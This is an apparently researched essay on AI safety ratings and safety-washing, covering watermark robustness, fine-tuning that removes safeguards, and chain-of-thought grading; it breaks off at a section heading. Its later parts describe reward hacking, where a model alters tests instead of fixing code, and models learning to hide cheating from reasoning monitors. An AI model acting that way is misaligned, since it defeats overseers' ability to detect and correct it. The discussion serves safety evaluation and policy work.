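# Credit for claimed design features in AI safety ratings, and the risk of safety-washing

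## Safety ratings, design features and the incentive to claim them

An AI safety rating, sometimes called an index or a scorecard, is a published grade or score that compares AI companies, models or products on safety. Raters usually draw up a list of indicators (single items such as "does the company watermark what its models produce?"), collect evidence on each, give credit, and combine the credit into a grade. Some of the credit is for design features, which are safeguards or properties that a company says it has built into a model, its training, or the system around it. Raters work from outside the company and can rarely examine the feature itself, so they have to decide how much to trust the company's claim, and companies know this. If a claim earns nearly as much credit as a working safeguard, it is easier for a company to get a good grade by making the claim than by building the safeguard.

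Many ratings come from small organisations outside industry and government. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, gives nine companies letter grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). SaferAI, another nonprofit, ranks developers' published frameworks for handling severe risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses public evidence to score companies on promises they had made to the US government. Zach Stein-Perlman announced another rating in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, describing it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". Stein-Perlman released a later version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, but admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and to seeing the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

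Readers still tend to remember the score. The Future of Life Institute wants policymakers and the public to use its grades to "discern genuine safety measures from empty commitments", and hopes the comparison will put reputational pressure on companies. Journalists report the grades, sometimes with a caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommended that business buyers use the scores to judge how a supplier governs itself, but warned that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use. It is less clear whether investors act on such ratings. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) draws on a survey of almost 3,000 companies whose data go to investors,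 but the survey covers how companies adopt AI, not how safely developers build it.

Raters grade design features, which are part of the product, as well as other things, such as a policy protecting employees who report dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a safeguard as a technical measure or process meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm, so a measure can count as a safeguard even if it fails. A company may claim a filter it never built. More plausibly, the filter runs on its consumer app but not on the version it sells to software developers, or it runs everywhere but a patient teenager can get around it. In each case, someone with enough access could find out whether the filter exists, where it runs and how well it works.

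### Four kinds of evidence

One such design feature is a misuse filter, a program that screens users' requests or a model's answers and blocks those that would help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. A rater might see four kinds of evidence for it.

The easiest to produce is a statement by the company, on its blog or in reply to a questionnaire, that its products have such a filter. Writing one takes an afternoon. Raters invite such statements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), for example, asked companies to "showcase" their practices and told them that the reviewers would take the answers into account. A statement carries some information, because people can quote it back at the company later.

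A detailed document is stronger evidence than a one-sentence claim, though it is still the company's own account. In a system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards), the company might explain which products run the filter, what subjects it covers, how often it blocks harmless questions by mistake, and what happens to a user who keeps trying to get past it. Such details are harder to invent than a single sentence because they have to be consistent with each other and former employees can compare them with what they remember.

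To test the filter, testers might send it a thousand harmful requests, disguised with known tricks, and find that thirty get through. Readers can interpret that figure only if they know how hard the testers tried, which version they attacked and who employed them. If the company ran the test and nobody outside saw it, the result is self-declared, like the blog post. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), on outside checks of whether companies follow their own safety rules, warns that even outside reviewers may mistakenly pass a company that does not comply, and that selling the company other services gives them a conflict of interest.

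A record of outcomes covers the attempts at misuse that the filter stopped after release, those it missed, and the harm that followed. The Future of Life Institute lists among OpenAI's strengths its regular reports on disrupting malicious uses of its systems. These come close to such a record, although OpenAI writes them and can report only the misuse it noticed. Records are also hard to interpret, because a year with few recorded incidents may mean that the filter works, that few people attacked it, or that the company was not looking. For rare catastrophes, the record stays nearly empty whether or not the filter works, so a good test can be better evidence than years without an incident.

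Credit does not always reflect these differences. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gave the developer Stability AI a point for external red-teaming (letting outsiders attack a system to find its flaws) because the company took part in a public red-teaming challenge, though a company can take part and do badly. In the same scoring, a company got no point if the researchers found no relevant evidence, so one that disclosed nothing scored the same as one that failed to meet the criterion.

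### What people have meant by safety-washing

The term "safety-washing", for overclaiming about safety, comes from greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, opens with a butterfly preserve in California. By Scholl's account, the oil company Chevron spent little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on advertisements featuring it. Scholl expected that as AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, drew more money and attention, more people would similarly have reason to present their projects as helping it. Scholl's example was a start-up that was training models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The term is older than the post, as a commenter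 remembered hearing it among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

Another forum post, in January 2023, directed the charge at companies. It defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it isn't. A company might pick whichever safety problem suits it, or show off a safety team to journalists while giving the team little power. If the label alone wins approval, the post argued, the company loses its reason to do the expensive part. A reader objected that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, and that the word could be used to attack people with other priorities. The objection has some force against accusations about a company's general attitude, but less against a claim about a particular filter, because people who disagree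 about whether filters matter can still agree on how many requests got through.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave the word a narrower meaning and a way to measure it. The paper is about benchmarks, standard sets of test questions on which developers report scores. Bigger models usually score higher on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean advertising this ordinary gain in ability as progress in safety, which a developer can do if scores on a "safety" benchmark rise along with the others.

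To find out which benchmarks allow it, Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and their scores on twelve tests of general ability. They used principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the models' scores varied most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and took each model's position along it as its capability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average, and the researchers counted anything under 40% as low. The correlation with capability was 81% for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions; 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations; and 79% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model satisfies human preferences in conversation.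 For a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's own opinion back, the correlation was minus 67%, so more capable models tended to do worse.

One of their cases shows how a rating could go wrong without anyone lying. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, contains ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and a companion set in which the text supplies the answer. The companion set mostly tests reading, with a capability correlation of 77%. BBQ's creators presented it as a contrast to the ambiguous questions, but Ren and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind had used it as a safety metric.

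The models in that study are now old, and the exact figures will have changed. A benchmark with a high correlation still has some value, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in at least one respect. But the correlation does show that a company can score well without having done any work aimed at safety. Later writers have stretched the word "safetywashing" again. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites Ren and colleagues but applies the word to organisations that create an appearance of safety by disclosing information or satisfying formal metrics that do little for actual safety. This meaning is closer to the one in the forum posts than to the one in the benchmark study.

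From here on, safety-washing means making a company or product appear safer than the evidence supports. Examples include presenting capability gains as safety gains and describing an untested filter as effective. The term applies even when the company sincerely believes its claims.

### Measures, targets and the work nobody measures

Ren and colleagues quote the usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose that, before any rating exists, only careful companies publicly describe their misuse filters. A description is then a fairly good sign of care, so a rater may start giving credit for it. Careless companies now have a reason to publish descriptions too. After a few rounds of ratings, every company has one, and descriptions no longer show which companies are careful, as they did before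 the rater gave credit for them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that rewarding a measure can harm the work as well as the measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests hardly capture, to drill basic skills, which tests capture fairly well. Standard economic models of the time could not represent this worry because they gave the worker only one task, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's model included several.

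In their model an employer pays a wage that rises with measured performance, and the worker divides effort among tasks. With two tasks of which the employer can measure only one, the best reward rate *a* for the measured task is

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ describes how much harder or easier effort on one task makes extra effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. The denominator reduces the best reward when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²). If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, C₁₂ is positive, which lowers the numerator and so the best reward. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the numerator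 is zero, and the employer should offer no reward for the measured task even if the measurement is perfect. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward rises.

A second version of the model explains why people who renovate their homes rarely pay a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and in the model the job is worthless without those qualities. The builder's fatigue depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided, so any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to put all of that effort into speed. A fixed fee works better because the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner likes. Commercial building contracts often do include bonuses or penalties for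 timing, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to the buyer's greater ability to specify and monitor quality.

For an AI company, the measured task might be describing a misuse filter, and the unmeasured task making it harder to break. The same engineers may do both, so time spent on one is taken from the other. But writing a careful description can also force a team to find out what the filter does, in which case credit for the description improves the filter. Whether the tasks compete or help each other probably depends on what the rater asks for. A company can say whether a filter exists without investigating it, but can hardly give an honest figure for how often attacks succeed without doing so. The parallel with employment is loose, since raters offer reputation rather than wages and companies have other reasons to care about misuse. But as in commercial building, a rater who can measure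 quality can safely give credit for the rest too.

### A worked example

In an invented example, credit for a misuse filter is worth 10 to a company, claiming to have the filter costs 1, and building one that works costs 8. A company that claims the filter without building it has probability q of being caught and losing L, which covers lost credit, bad press and any other harm. A company that builds the filter and claims it gains 10 − 1 − 8 = 1. One that only claims it can expect 9 − qL. A company that does neither gains 0.

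Declaring alone therefore beats building whenever qL is below 8. If L is 20, that means whenever q is below 0.4.

| Chance of detection (q), with L = 20 | Build and declare | Declare only | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

Whether building the filter is better than pretending to have it depends only on the cost of the filter and the expected penalty, because both companies collect the credit. Doubling the credit to 20 makes both courses more attractive and leaves the threshold at 8. Cutting the credit can do harm by driving out honest builders first. If a suspicious rater lowers the credit for every claimed filter to 8, building loses 1, while declaring a filter without building it still yields a gain as long as qL is below 7.

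Giving more credit for stronger evidence works much better. Suppose a bare statement earns 3, a filter that passes an outside test earns 10, and the test is free and accurate. Building the filter still yields 1. Declaring it without building it yields 2 − qL, which is higher only if qL is below 1, or q is below 0.05 when L is 20. Because a false claim earns so little, the rater can deter it with a much lower chance of catching it.

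In practice, q, the chance of detection, may be low. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot independently verify company claims and must assume official reports are truthful, so detection depends on researchers, journalists and employees who speak out. But a filter usually benefits the company apart from improving its grade, because it prevents scandals and lawsuits. If that benefit is worth 3, the net cost of building the filter is 5, and falsely claiming to have one is the better choice for the company only when q is below 0.25.

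A fourth course is probably the most tempting. The company builds a weak filter for 2 and truthfully announces that it has a misuse filter. It gains 7, which is 6 points more than the company that spent 8 on a good filter. A larger L changes nothing, because the company hasn't lied. Only a rater who checks how well the filter works can tell the two companies apart.

### When punishment produces silence

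*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) uses an economic model of environmental disclosure to study how companies mislead with true statements. It defines greenwash as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad. One of its examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Another is a US government programme that let electric utilities choose how to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Participants' emissions rose between 1995 and 2003, but they reported reductions because the rules let them report on successful projects and leave out the company as a whole. Utilities outside the programme cut their emissions over the same years.

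In the model, punishing selective disclosure, the obvious remedy, can go wrong. A firm has two activities, each of which turns out well for the environment with probability r. Before reporting, its manager learns the result of each activity with probability θ. The manager can prove a result or withhold it, but cannot lie. If the manager reveals one success and nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If the manager was hiding a failure, the activist exposes it with some probability and imposes a penalty. A manager who knows of one success and one failure faces a hard choice between revealing both, revealing only the success, and revealing nothing.

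With no penalty, the manager reveals only the success. This selective disclosure becomes less common as the expected penalty grows, and it stops once the penalty exceeds the difference in value between a success and a failure. Firms with r below 1/(2 − θ) then reveal both results, and firms above it reveal neither. If θ = 0.5, the dividing line is two thirds. A firm with a poor reputation (r = 0.3) reveals everything, because outsiders already expected failures and the success is news. A firm with r = 0.8 reveals nothing, because outsiders already expected successes and full disclosure would mainly confirm a failure. Lyon and Maxwell call firms like the second "uninformed greens". The penalty therefore stops the firms with better prospects from disclosing their successes, which the public used to learn about.

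An AI company with a good reputation and incomplete knowledge of its own safeguards might likewise respond to a rater who attacks every gap in its system card by publishing a shorter card next time. Lyon and Maxwell mention interviews in which many managers worried that promoting their good deeds would look self-serving. They also note that activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change, but paid less attention to Exxon, which was loudly sceptical about the problem.

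A similar danger arises in the numerical example if critics wrongly accuse an honest builder one time in twenty. If an accusation lowers the builder's payoff by 20, the expected loss of 1 cancels the gain of 1 from making the claim, and the builder would do just as well by staying silent. Harsher penalties make this worse unless the critics become more accurate.

The evidence from environmental reporting is more encouraging than the theory. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space in their annual reports given to environmental matters, which Lyon and Maxwell read as a response to greater scrutiny. In *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (2012), Marquis and Toffel asked what deters companies from reporting their relatively harmless impacts while hiding the rest. In a 2016 LSE blog post, researchers who had measured this selective disclosure named scrutiny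 from civil society and the spread of transparency norms as key influences on it. Tom Lyon's later research on companies that understate their environmental record, described in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, found that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate. Many AI developers are growing fast, so for them silence may be a smaller risk than exaggeration.

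Lyon and Maxwell's model also suggests a remedy, because fewer firms stay silent as θ rises. At θ = 0.9 the dividing line moves up to about 0.91, and the firm with r = 0.8 reveals both results, because outsiders assume that it knows them and treat silence as a bad sign. A rater could get some of this effect by first asking companies whether they have tested a safeguard, then counting a missing result against those that have. Economists had already found that an audience that assumes the worst about missing information can induce an informed firm to disclose everything. Giving no credit for silence applies that principle, but the result depends on firms being unable to lie. If a rater gives no credit for silence but accepts unsupported statements, a company with no evidence has a strong incentive to make such a statement.

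### The case for credit on trust

It can be reasonable for raters to accept a company's word, because outsiders cannot observe much of what matters, such as how a company monitors models it uses only internally. A rater who gave no credit without a test would have to leave those subjects out. Giving credit also gives companies a reason to discuss them. When the Future of Life Institute released its winter 2025 grades, Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it a win for transparency that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time, providing "critical new information to the public".

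Trust can also help to set norms. Companies can learn from an indicator what outsiders expect of them, and once several have published something, a company that has not must explain why. Published claims are also useful to critics, who can show that a written claim is false, whereas claims made in conversation can change with the listener. In the discussion under Scholl's post, one researcher recommended a questionnaire for authors who say that their papers reduce existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future). A critic replied that people would fill it in as a box-ticking exercise, and that it would lead researchers to make claims about safety even when they had nothing to say about it. A defender of the questionnaire accepted that people would exploit it, but thought they could exploit vague talk more easily.

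It is harder to establish how much information companies have disclosed because they would get credit for it. Cumming was writing for the rater, and by Axios's count five companies again answered the survey in summer 2026, now out of nine. One disclosure seems to have had another cause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after journalists revealed that the policy contained highly restrictive clauses against criticising the company.

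## Watermarks and protection against fine-tuning as rated features

Current Harms, one of the domains (groups of indicators) that reviewers grade in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, covers what the Future of Life Institute describes as "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Two of its nine indicators concern design features: whether a company marks its models' output so that others can recognise it as AI-generated, and whether it prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Reviewers read the entries on both and grade the domain as a whole, with no fixed weights. Most entries record that a feature exists or that a law requires it, and none includes a figure for how well it works.

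### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A simple watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select half of the vocabulary, then makes that half slightly more likely to be picked. Readers don't notice because the favoured half changes at every step. Someone with the key can reconstruct each split and count the favoured tokens, which will make up about half of ordinary text by chance but more than half of watermarked text.

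Google's SynthID-Text works differently. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that it draws several candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities, scores each one using the key and the preceding tokens, and runs a knockout tournament that favours high scores. In the configuration that companies report using, this doesn't change how likely any single response is. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them.

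Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the strength of the signal for a one-round tournament in which every token scores 0 or 1. In unmarked text the chance of a 1 is one half. In marked text it is

1/2 + (1 − C)/4,

where C is the probability that two independent draws at that step would produce the same token. If the model is choosing among four equally likely words, C is 0.25 and the chance of a 1 is about 0.69. If only one word is possible, C is 1 and the signal disappears. This is why watermarks are weak in computer code, mathematics and short factual answers.

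Suppose the model had four equal choices at every step of a 200-token passage. An unmarked passage would contain about 100 ones and a marked passage about 137. Delbianco and colleagues use a cautious threshold, which here would be about 122 ones for a detector meant to wrongly flag at most 1% of unmarked passages. Replacing one token can change several scores, because each score depends on the token itself and, in SynthID-Text, usually on the four before it. If an editor replaces a random 10% of tokens, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the signal remains, and the expected count falls to the threshold. Replacing 25% leaves 24% of the signal and a count of about 109. At that level of editing, marked passages would need to be nearly 1,200 tokens long for their average count to reach the threshold. Figures for deployed watermarks will differ, because they use several rounds and the choices in real prose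 are uneven.

Metadata is information attached to a file, such as a signed record of which program made an image. It can carry more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot or a change of file format can remove it, and it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) treats watermarking and metadata as separate methods. The Index covers both under "watermarking", although its entries usually specify which one a company uses.

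### What the watermark entries establish

Google's entry for text is "Yes (SynthID)", and the Index lists "strong watermark protection" among the company's achievements. The entry shows that Google has put a published method into its products, but not how often the detector finds the mark. Few outsiders could check, because Google limits the text detector to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers on a waiting list. Google did evaluate the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, but that comparison measured whether users liked marked responses less (they didn't) rather than detection.

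The entry for OpenAI's images is "No watermarking (C2PA metadata)", with a note that people can remove the metadata by accident or on purpose. C2PA is an industry standard for signed records. The note describes metadata fairly, but the entry was out of date. On 19 May, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was adding SynthID watermarks to its images and opening a public tool for checking them. The Index relies on public statements and collected evidence until 3 June, but it missed this announcement, so OpenAI lost credit for the feature.

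DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all get a "Yes" because a Chinese national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content. The entry adds that the government has acted against companies that don't comply. This is evidence that the three companies have a legal duty and face some pressure to comply, but not that any of them complies or that their text contains a watermark. According to the Index's summary, the standard requires visible labels where content could mislead the public, and metadata in files, but hidden marks within the content are optional. A student who copies text out of a chatbot could easily leave a visible label behind. An older Chinese regulation does require built-in watermarks, according to the same summary, but the entry doesn't rely on it.

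If legal duties count as evidence, nearly every company will soon have a "Yes". Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. About 190 organisations have also signed a voluntary code that commits them to watermarking text longer than 200 tokens. The Index found no watermark at Anthropic, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists Opus 4.7, the model the Index assessed, among the models whose text is watermarked. Once every company has a watermark, raters can distinguish between companies on this feature only by assessing how well each watermark works.

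### How often detectors find the mark

The most detailed company figures come from OpenAI, which began introducing a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. In passages about psychology, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". A Korean news report, *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입* (정, 2026), reports that swapping 10% of the words in 400-token passages for synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and swapping 25% lowered it to 17%.

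These results are self-reported, but a company looking for easy credit would have been unlikely to publish the last one. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". The company is restricting its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors.

Nemecek and colleagues had no stake in the product and no access to it, so they ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 500 questions. At a 1% false-positive rate, their detector caught 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. They also generated ten samples for each of 364 programming problems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, detection of watermarked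 code scored 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other. Between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

The tests don't show that OpenAI's watermark is twice as good as Google's, because they used different models, texts and detectors. Nemecek and colleagues scored passages by a simple average, although Google also supplies a trained detector. The trained detector may not help much on text unlike its training data, where it "degrades sharply" according to *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark. Nobody outside Google or Anthropic can say how their deployed versions perform, since neither company has published the settings or given outsiders a detector that reports its score.

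The false-positive rate matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose a watermarked model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, each 400 tokens long. At 95% detection, the detector flags 95 of those 100 and about 9 of the other 900. If the students who submitted the 100 essays each change a quarter of the words and detection falls to 17%, the detector flags 17 of theirs and the same 9 or so others, so about a third of the flags are wrong. Even a correct detection can mislead. Anthropic warns that text a person wrote and Claude only proofread can carry the mark.

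### Why fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

A model learns to refuse harmful requests in training, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it adjusts the same weights. Nothing in this process preserves the refusals unless the examples include some. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that a handful of harmful examples could undo a commercial model's safety training, and that even harmless examples weakened it to some extent.

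The danger depends on who holds the weights, so the Index distinguishes three situations. If a company keeps the weights and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can't retrain the model. If a company offers hosted fine-tuning, customers send it examples, and it trains and runs the customised model on its own machines. The company can inspect the examples, keep its misuse filters running and close an account. If a company releases the weights, anyone can download them, retrain them in private and run the retrained model without filters, and the company can't recall the copies.

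The Index lists "Frontier model weights protected" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have released the weights of their most advanced models with "no tamper-resistant safeguards". For hosted fine-tuning at Anthropic and Google, the Index says "safety mitigations are in place" and cites product pages from Amazon and Google, but it reports no test of whether a customised model still refuses harmful requests.

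### Credit for keeping the weights private

Withholding the weights therefore counts in a company's favour even if an hour of fine-tuning would remove all of its model's refusals. A company can also benefit from publishing nothing about fine-tuning or weight releases for its frontier models, because the Index then treats these as not publicly accessible. "Protected" also does not mean that the weights are safe from theft, because the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on securing them.

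But access control is a real protection, and it is reasonable to reward it, because someone who cannot get the weights cannot retrain them, however weak the safety training is. It is also unusually easy to observe. Anyone can look for a download link, so a company that claimed to withhold a model while offering it to the public would be found out the same day. In the terms of the earlier worked example, q is close to 1 for that lie, but lower for a claim that nobody has stolen the weights.

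Withholding weights also has drawbacks, some of which appear in the same domain. The user privacy indicator covers whether people can run powerful models on their own machines, which requires the weights. A company that releases them can therefore look worse on one indicator and better on another, and each reviewer decides how to balance the two. The clearest entry would describe private weights as access control and list the durability of the safety training as unknown.

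### Tests of tamper resistance

A tamper-resistant safeguard would let a company release weights with less risk, because the protection would survive further training. The Index reports no such safeguard at any company, and does not settle whether the smaller models that OpenAI and Google have released have one. The evidence for such safeguards comes from research instead. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reports that safeguards in models trained against simulated tampering withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

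Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined that method and another. They found that small changes to the test, such as a different random seed or a different implementation of the same attack, could break a safeguard that had looked durable. They advised limiting each claim to the attacks actually tested, since a defence can easily look stronger than it is, but they didn't conclude that durable safeguards are impossible.

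O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had more success with a different approach, removing text related to biological threats from the data before training their models. This left less dangerous knowledge for fine-tuning to restore. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. These are the developers' own results, and the experience with earlier methods is a good reason to want independent replication.

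### What a sufficient test report would contain

A rater wouldn't need the secret key or the details of an attack to give credit for performance. A short report could be enough if it covered the following.

| Item | Text watermark | Protection against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Share of marked passages missed and of unmarked passages flagged, with the number tested | Share of harmful requests answered before and after fine-tuning, and of harmless ones refused |
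| Conditions | Length, subject, language, and amount and kind of editing | Amount of further training, general type of data, range of settings and number of repeats |
| Tester | Who ran and paid for the test, and what access they had | The same, and whether they could choose their own methods |
| Date | When the test took place | When the test took place |
| Product version | Model, watermark settings and detector | Exact weights, or the hosted service with its filters |

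Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable in six of its older models if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words. A test at the default settings would miss this problem. Delbianco and colleagues propose that detectors report "inconclusive" when the evidence is weak, which would make it harder for a company to present a doubtful result as a clear one.

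OpenAI's published figures cover error rates and some conditions, but OpenAI ran the tests itself. Nemecek and colleagues were independent, but had to test a public version instead of a product. To combine the advantages of both, a company could give outside testers matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this would take little effort, because producing the matched outputs requires little more than changing a setting. The EU code already commits its signatories to testing their watermarks across different lengths and uses, and against paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attack. The Index's publishers could ask for those results for the next edition.

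## The claim that a model's reasoning is kept free of training pressure

Outsiders could roughly test a text watermark by running a public version of it, but they can't test a claim about how a company trained its model this way, because the training records and scoring code stay inside the company. One such claim concerns the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. A company may say that it keeps this reasoning away from its graders, the programs and models that score outputs during training. Many safety researchers recommend this practice, so the claim makes a company look careful. By May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that some of their graders had been given the reasoning anyway.

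### Why graders should not read the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the grader checks whether the program passes a set of tests. The model might write in its reasoning that the bug is too hard to fix and that it will alter the tests instead, and then do so. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

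If the grader has access only to the finished program, a model that plans to cheat gains nothing by leaving the plan out of its reasoning, and an engineer who reads the reasoning can discover the cheating and fix the task. If the grader also reads the reasoning and deducts points for plans to cheat, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and training reinforces both. After enough episodes, the reasoning may look honest while the cheating continues. Developers can put pressure on the reasoning unintentionally. For example, a grader that prefers confident work might lower a model's score for admitting in its reasoning that it guessed.

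The reasoning is worth protecting because it helps overseers so much. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a GPT-4o monitor that could read a more advanced model's reasoning was much better at detecting reward hacking in programming tasks than a monitor that had only the model's actions and outputs. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the rate at which monitors caught it by over 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, but monitors also caught it very often without any reasoning.

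*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing. First, hard tasks require the model to write out its reasoning. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a model can carry an intermediate result back to its earlier layers only by writing it down, so any long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. People can usually read this text because the models learned from human writing.

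Training can probably remove incriminating reasoning more easily when a model writes it out of habit than when the model needs it to complete the task. A model that can sabotage a project without written planning could drop an incriminating sentence and still do the same damage. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore warn that grading a model's reasoning directly may make it a less faithful record. They don't rule out such grading, because some kinds of supervision might make models reason more safely, and a developer could decide that this gain outweighs a small loss of monitorability (how reliably an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions).

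### A question about principles

The Future of Life Institute raises the subject in the survey for its summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The survey asks whether a company agrees with three principles and lets it tick as many as it likes:

- Models should reason in ways that humans can understand, and developers should avoid opaque methods.
- Developers should exercise caution when they apply training pressure to a model's reasoning, especially to remove "undesired reasoning", because this could foster deception.
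- Companies should report the training pressures they apply to reasoning.

OpenAI ticked only the principle about caution. Z.ai appears to have ticked that principle and the one about understandable reasoning. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey but seem to have left this question blank, and the other four companies didn't return it. No company ticked the principle about reporting.

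Even if a company ticked every box, readers would learn little about what it did. A company can sincerely favour caution while a bug feeds its model's reasoning to a grader. One that grades reasoning on purpose could also tick the box, since "caution" rules nothing out. OpenAI's written comment was more useful than its tick. In it, OpenAI mentioned an update from early May about "limited accidental CoT grading in some released models" (CoT is short for chain of thought), and told the Future of Life Institute that it had fixed the faults and found no clear evidence of harm to monitorability. OpenAI volunteered this even though it had not endorsed the principle of reporting such faults. Anthropic had published its own faults by then but apparently gave no answer.

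The survey could instead ask companies in what share of training episodes any grader had access to the chain of thought, and how they checked. Some companies might not know, and that would also be useful to learn.

### Three faults at Anthropic

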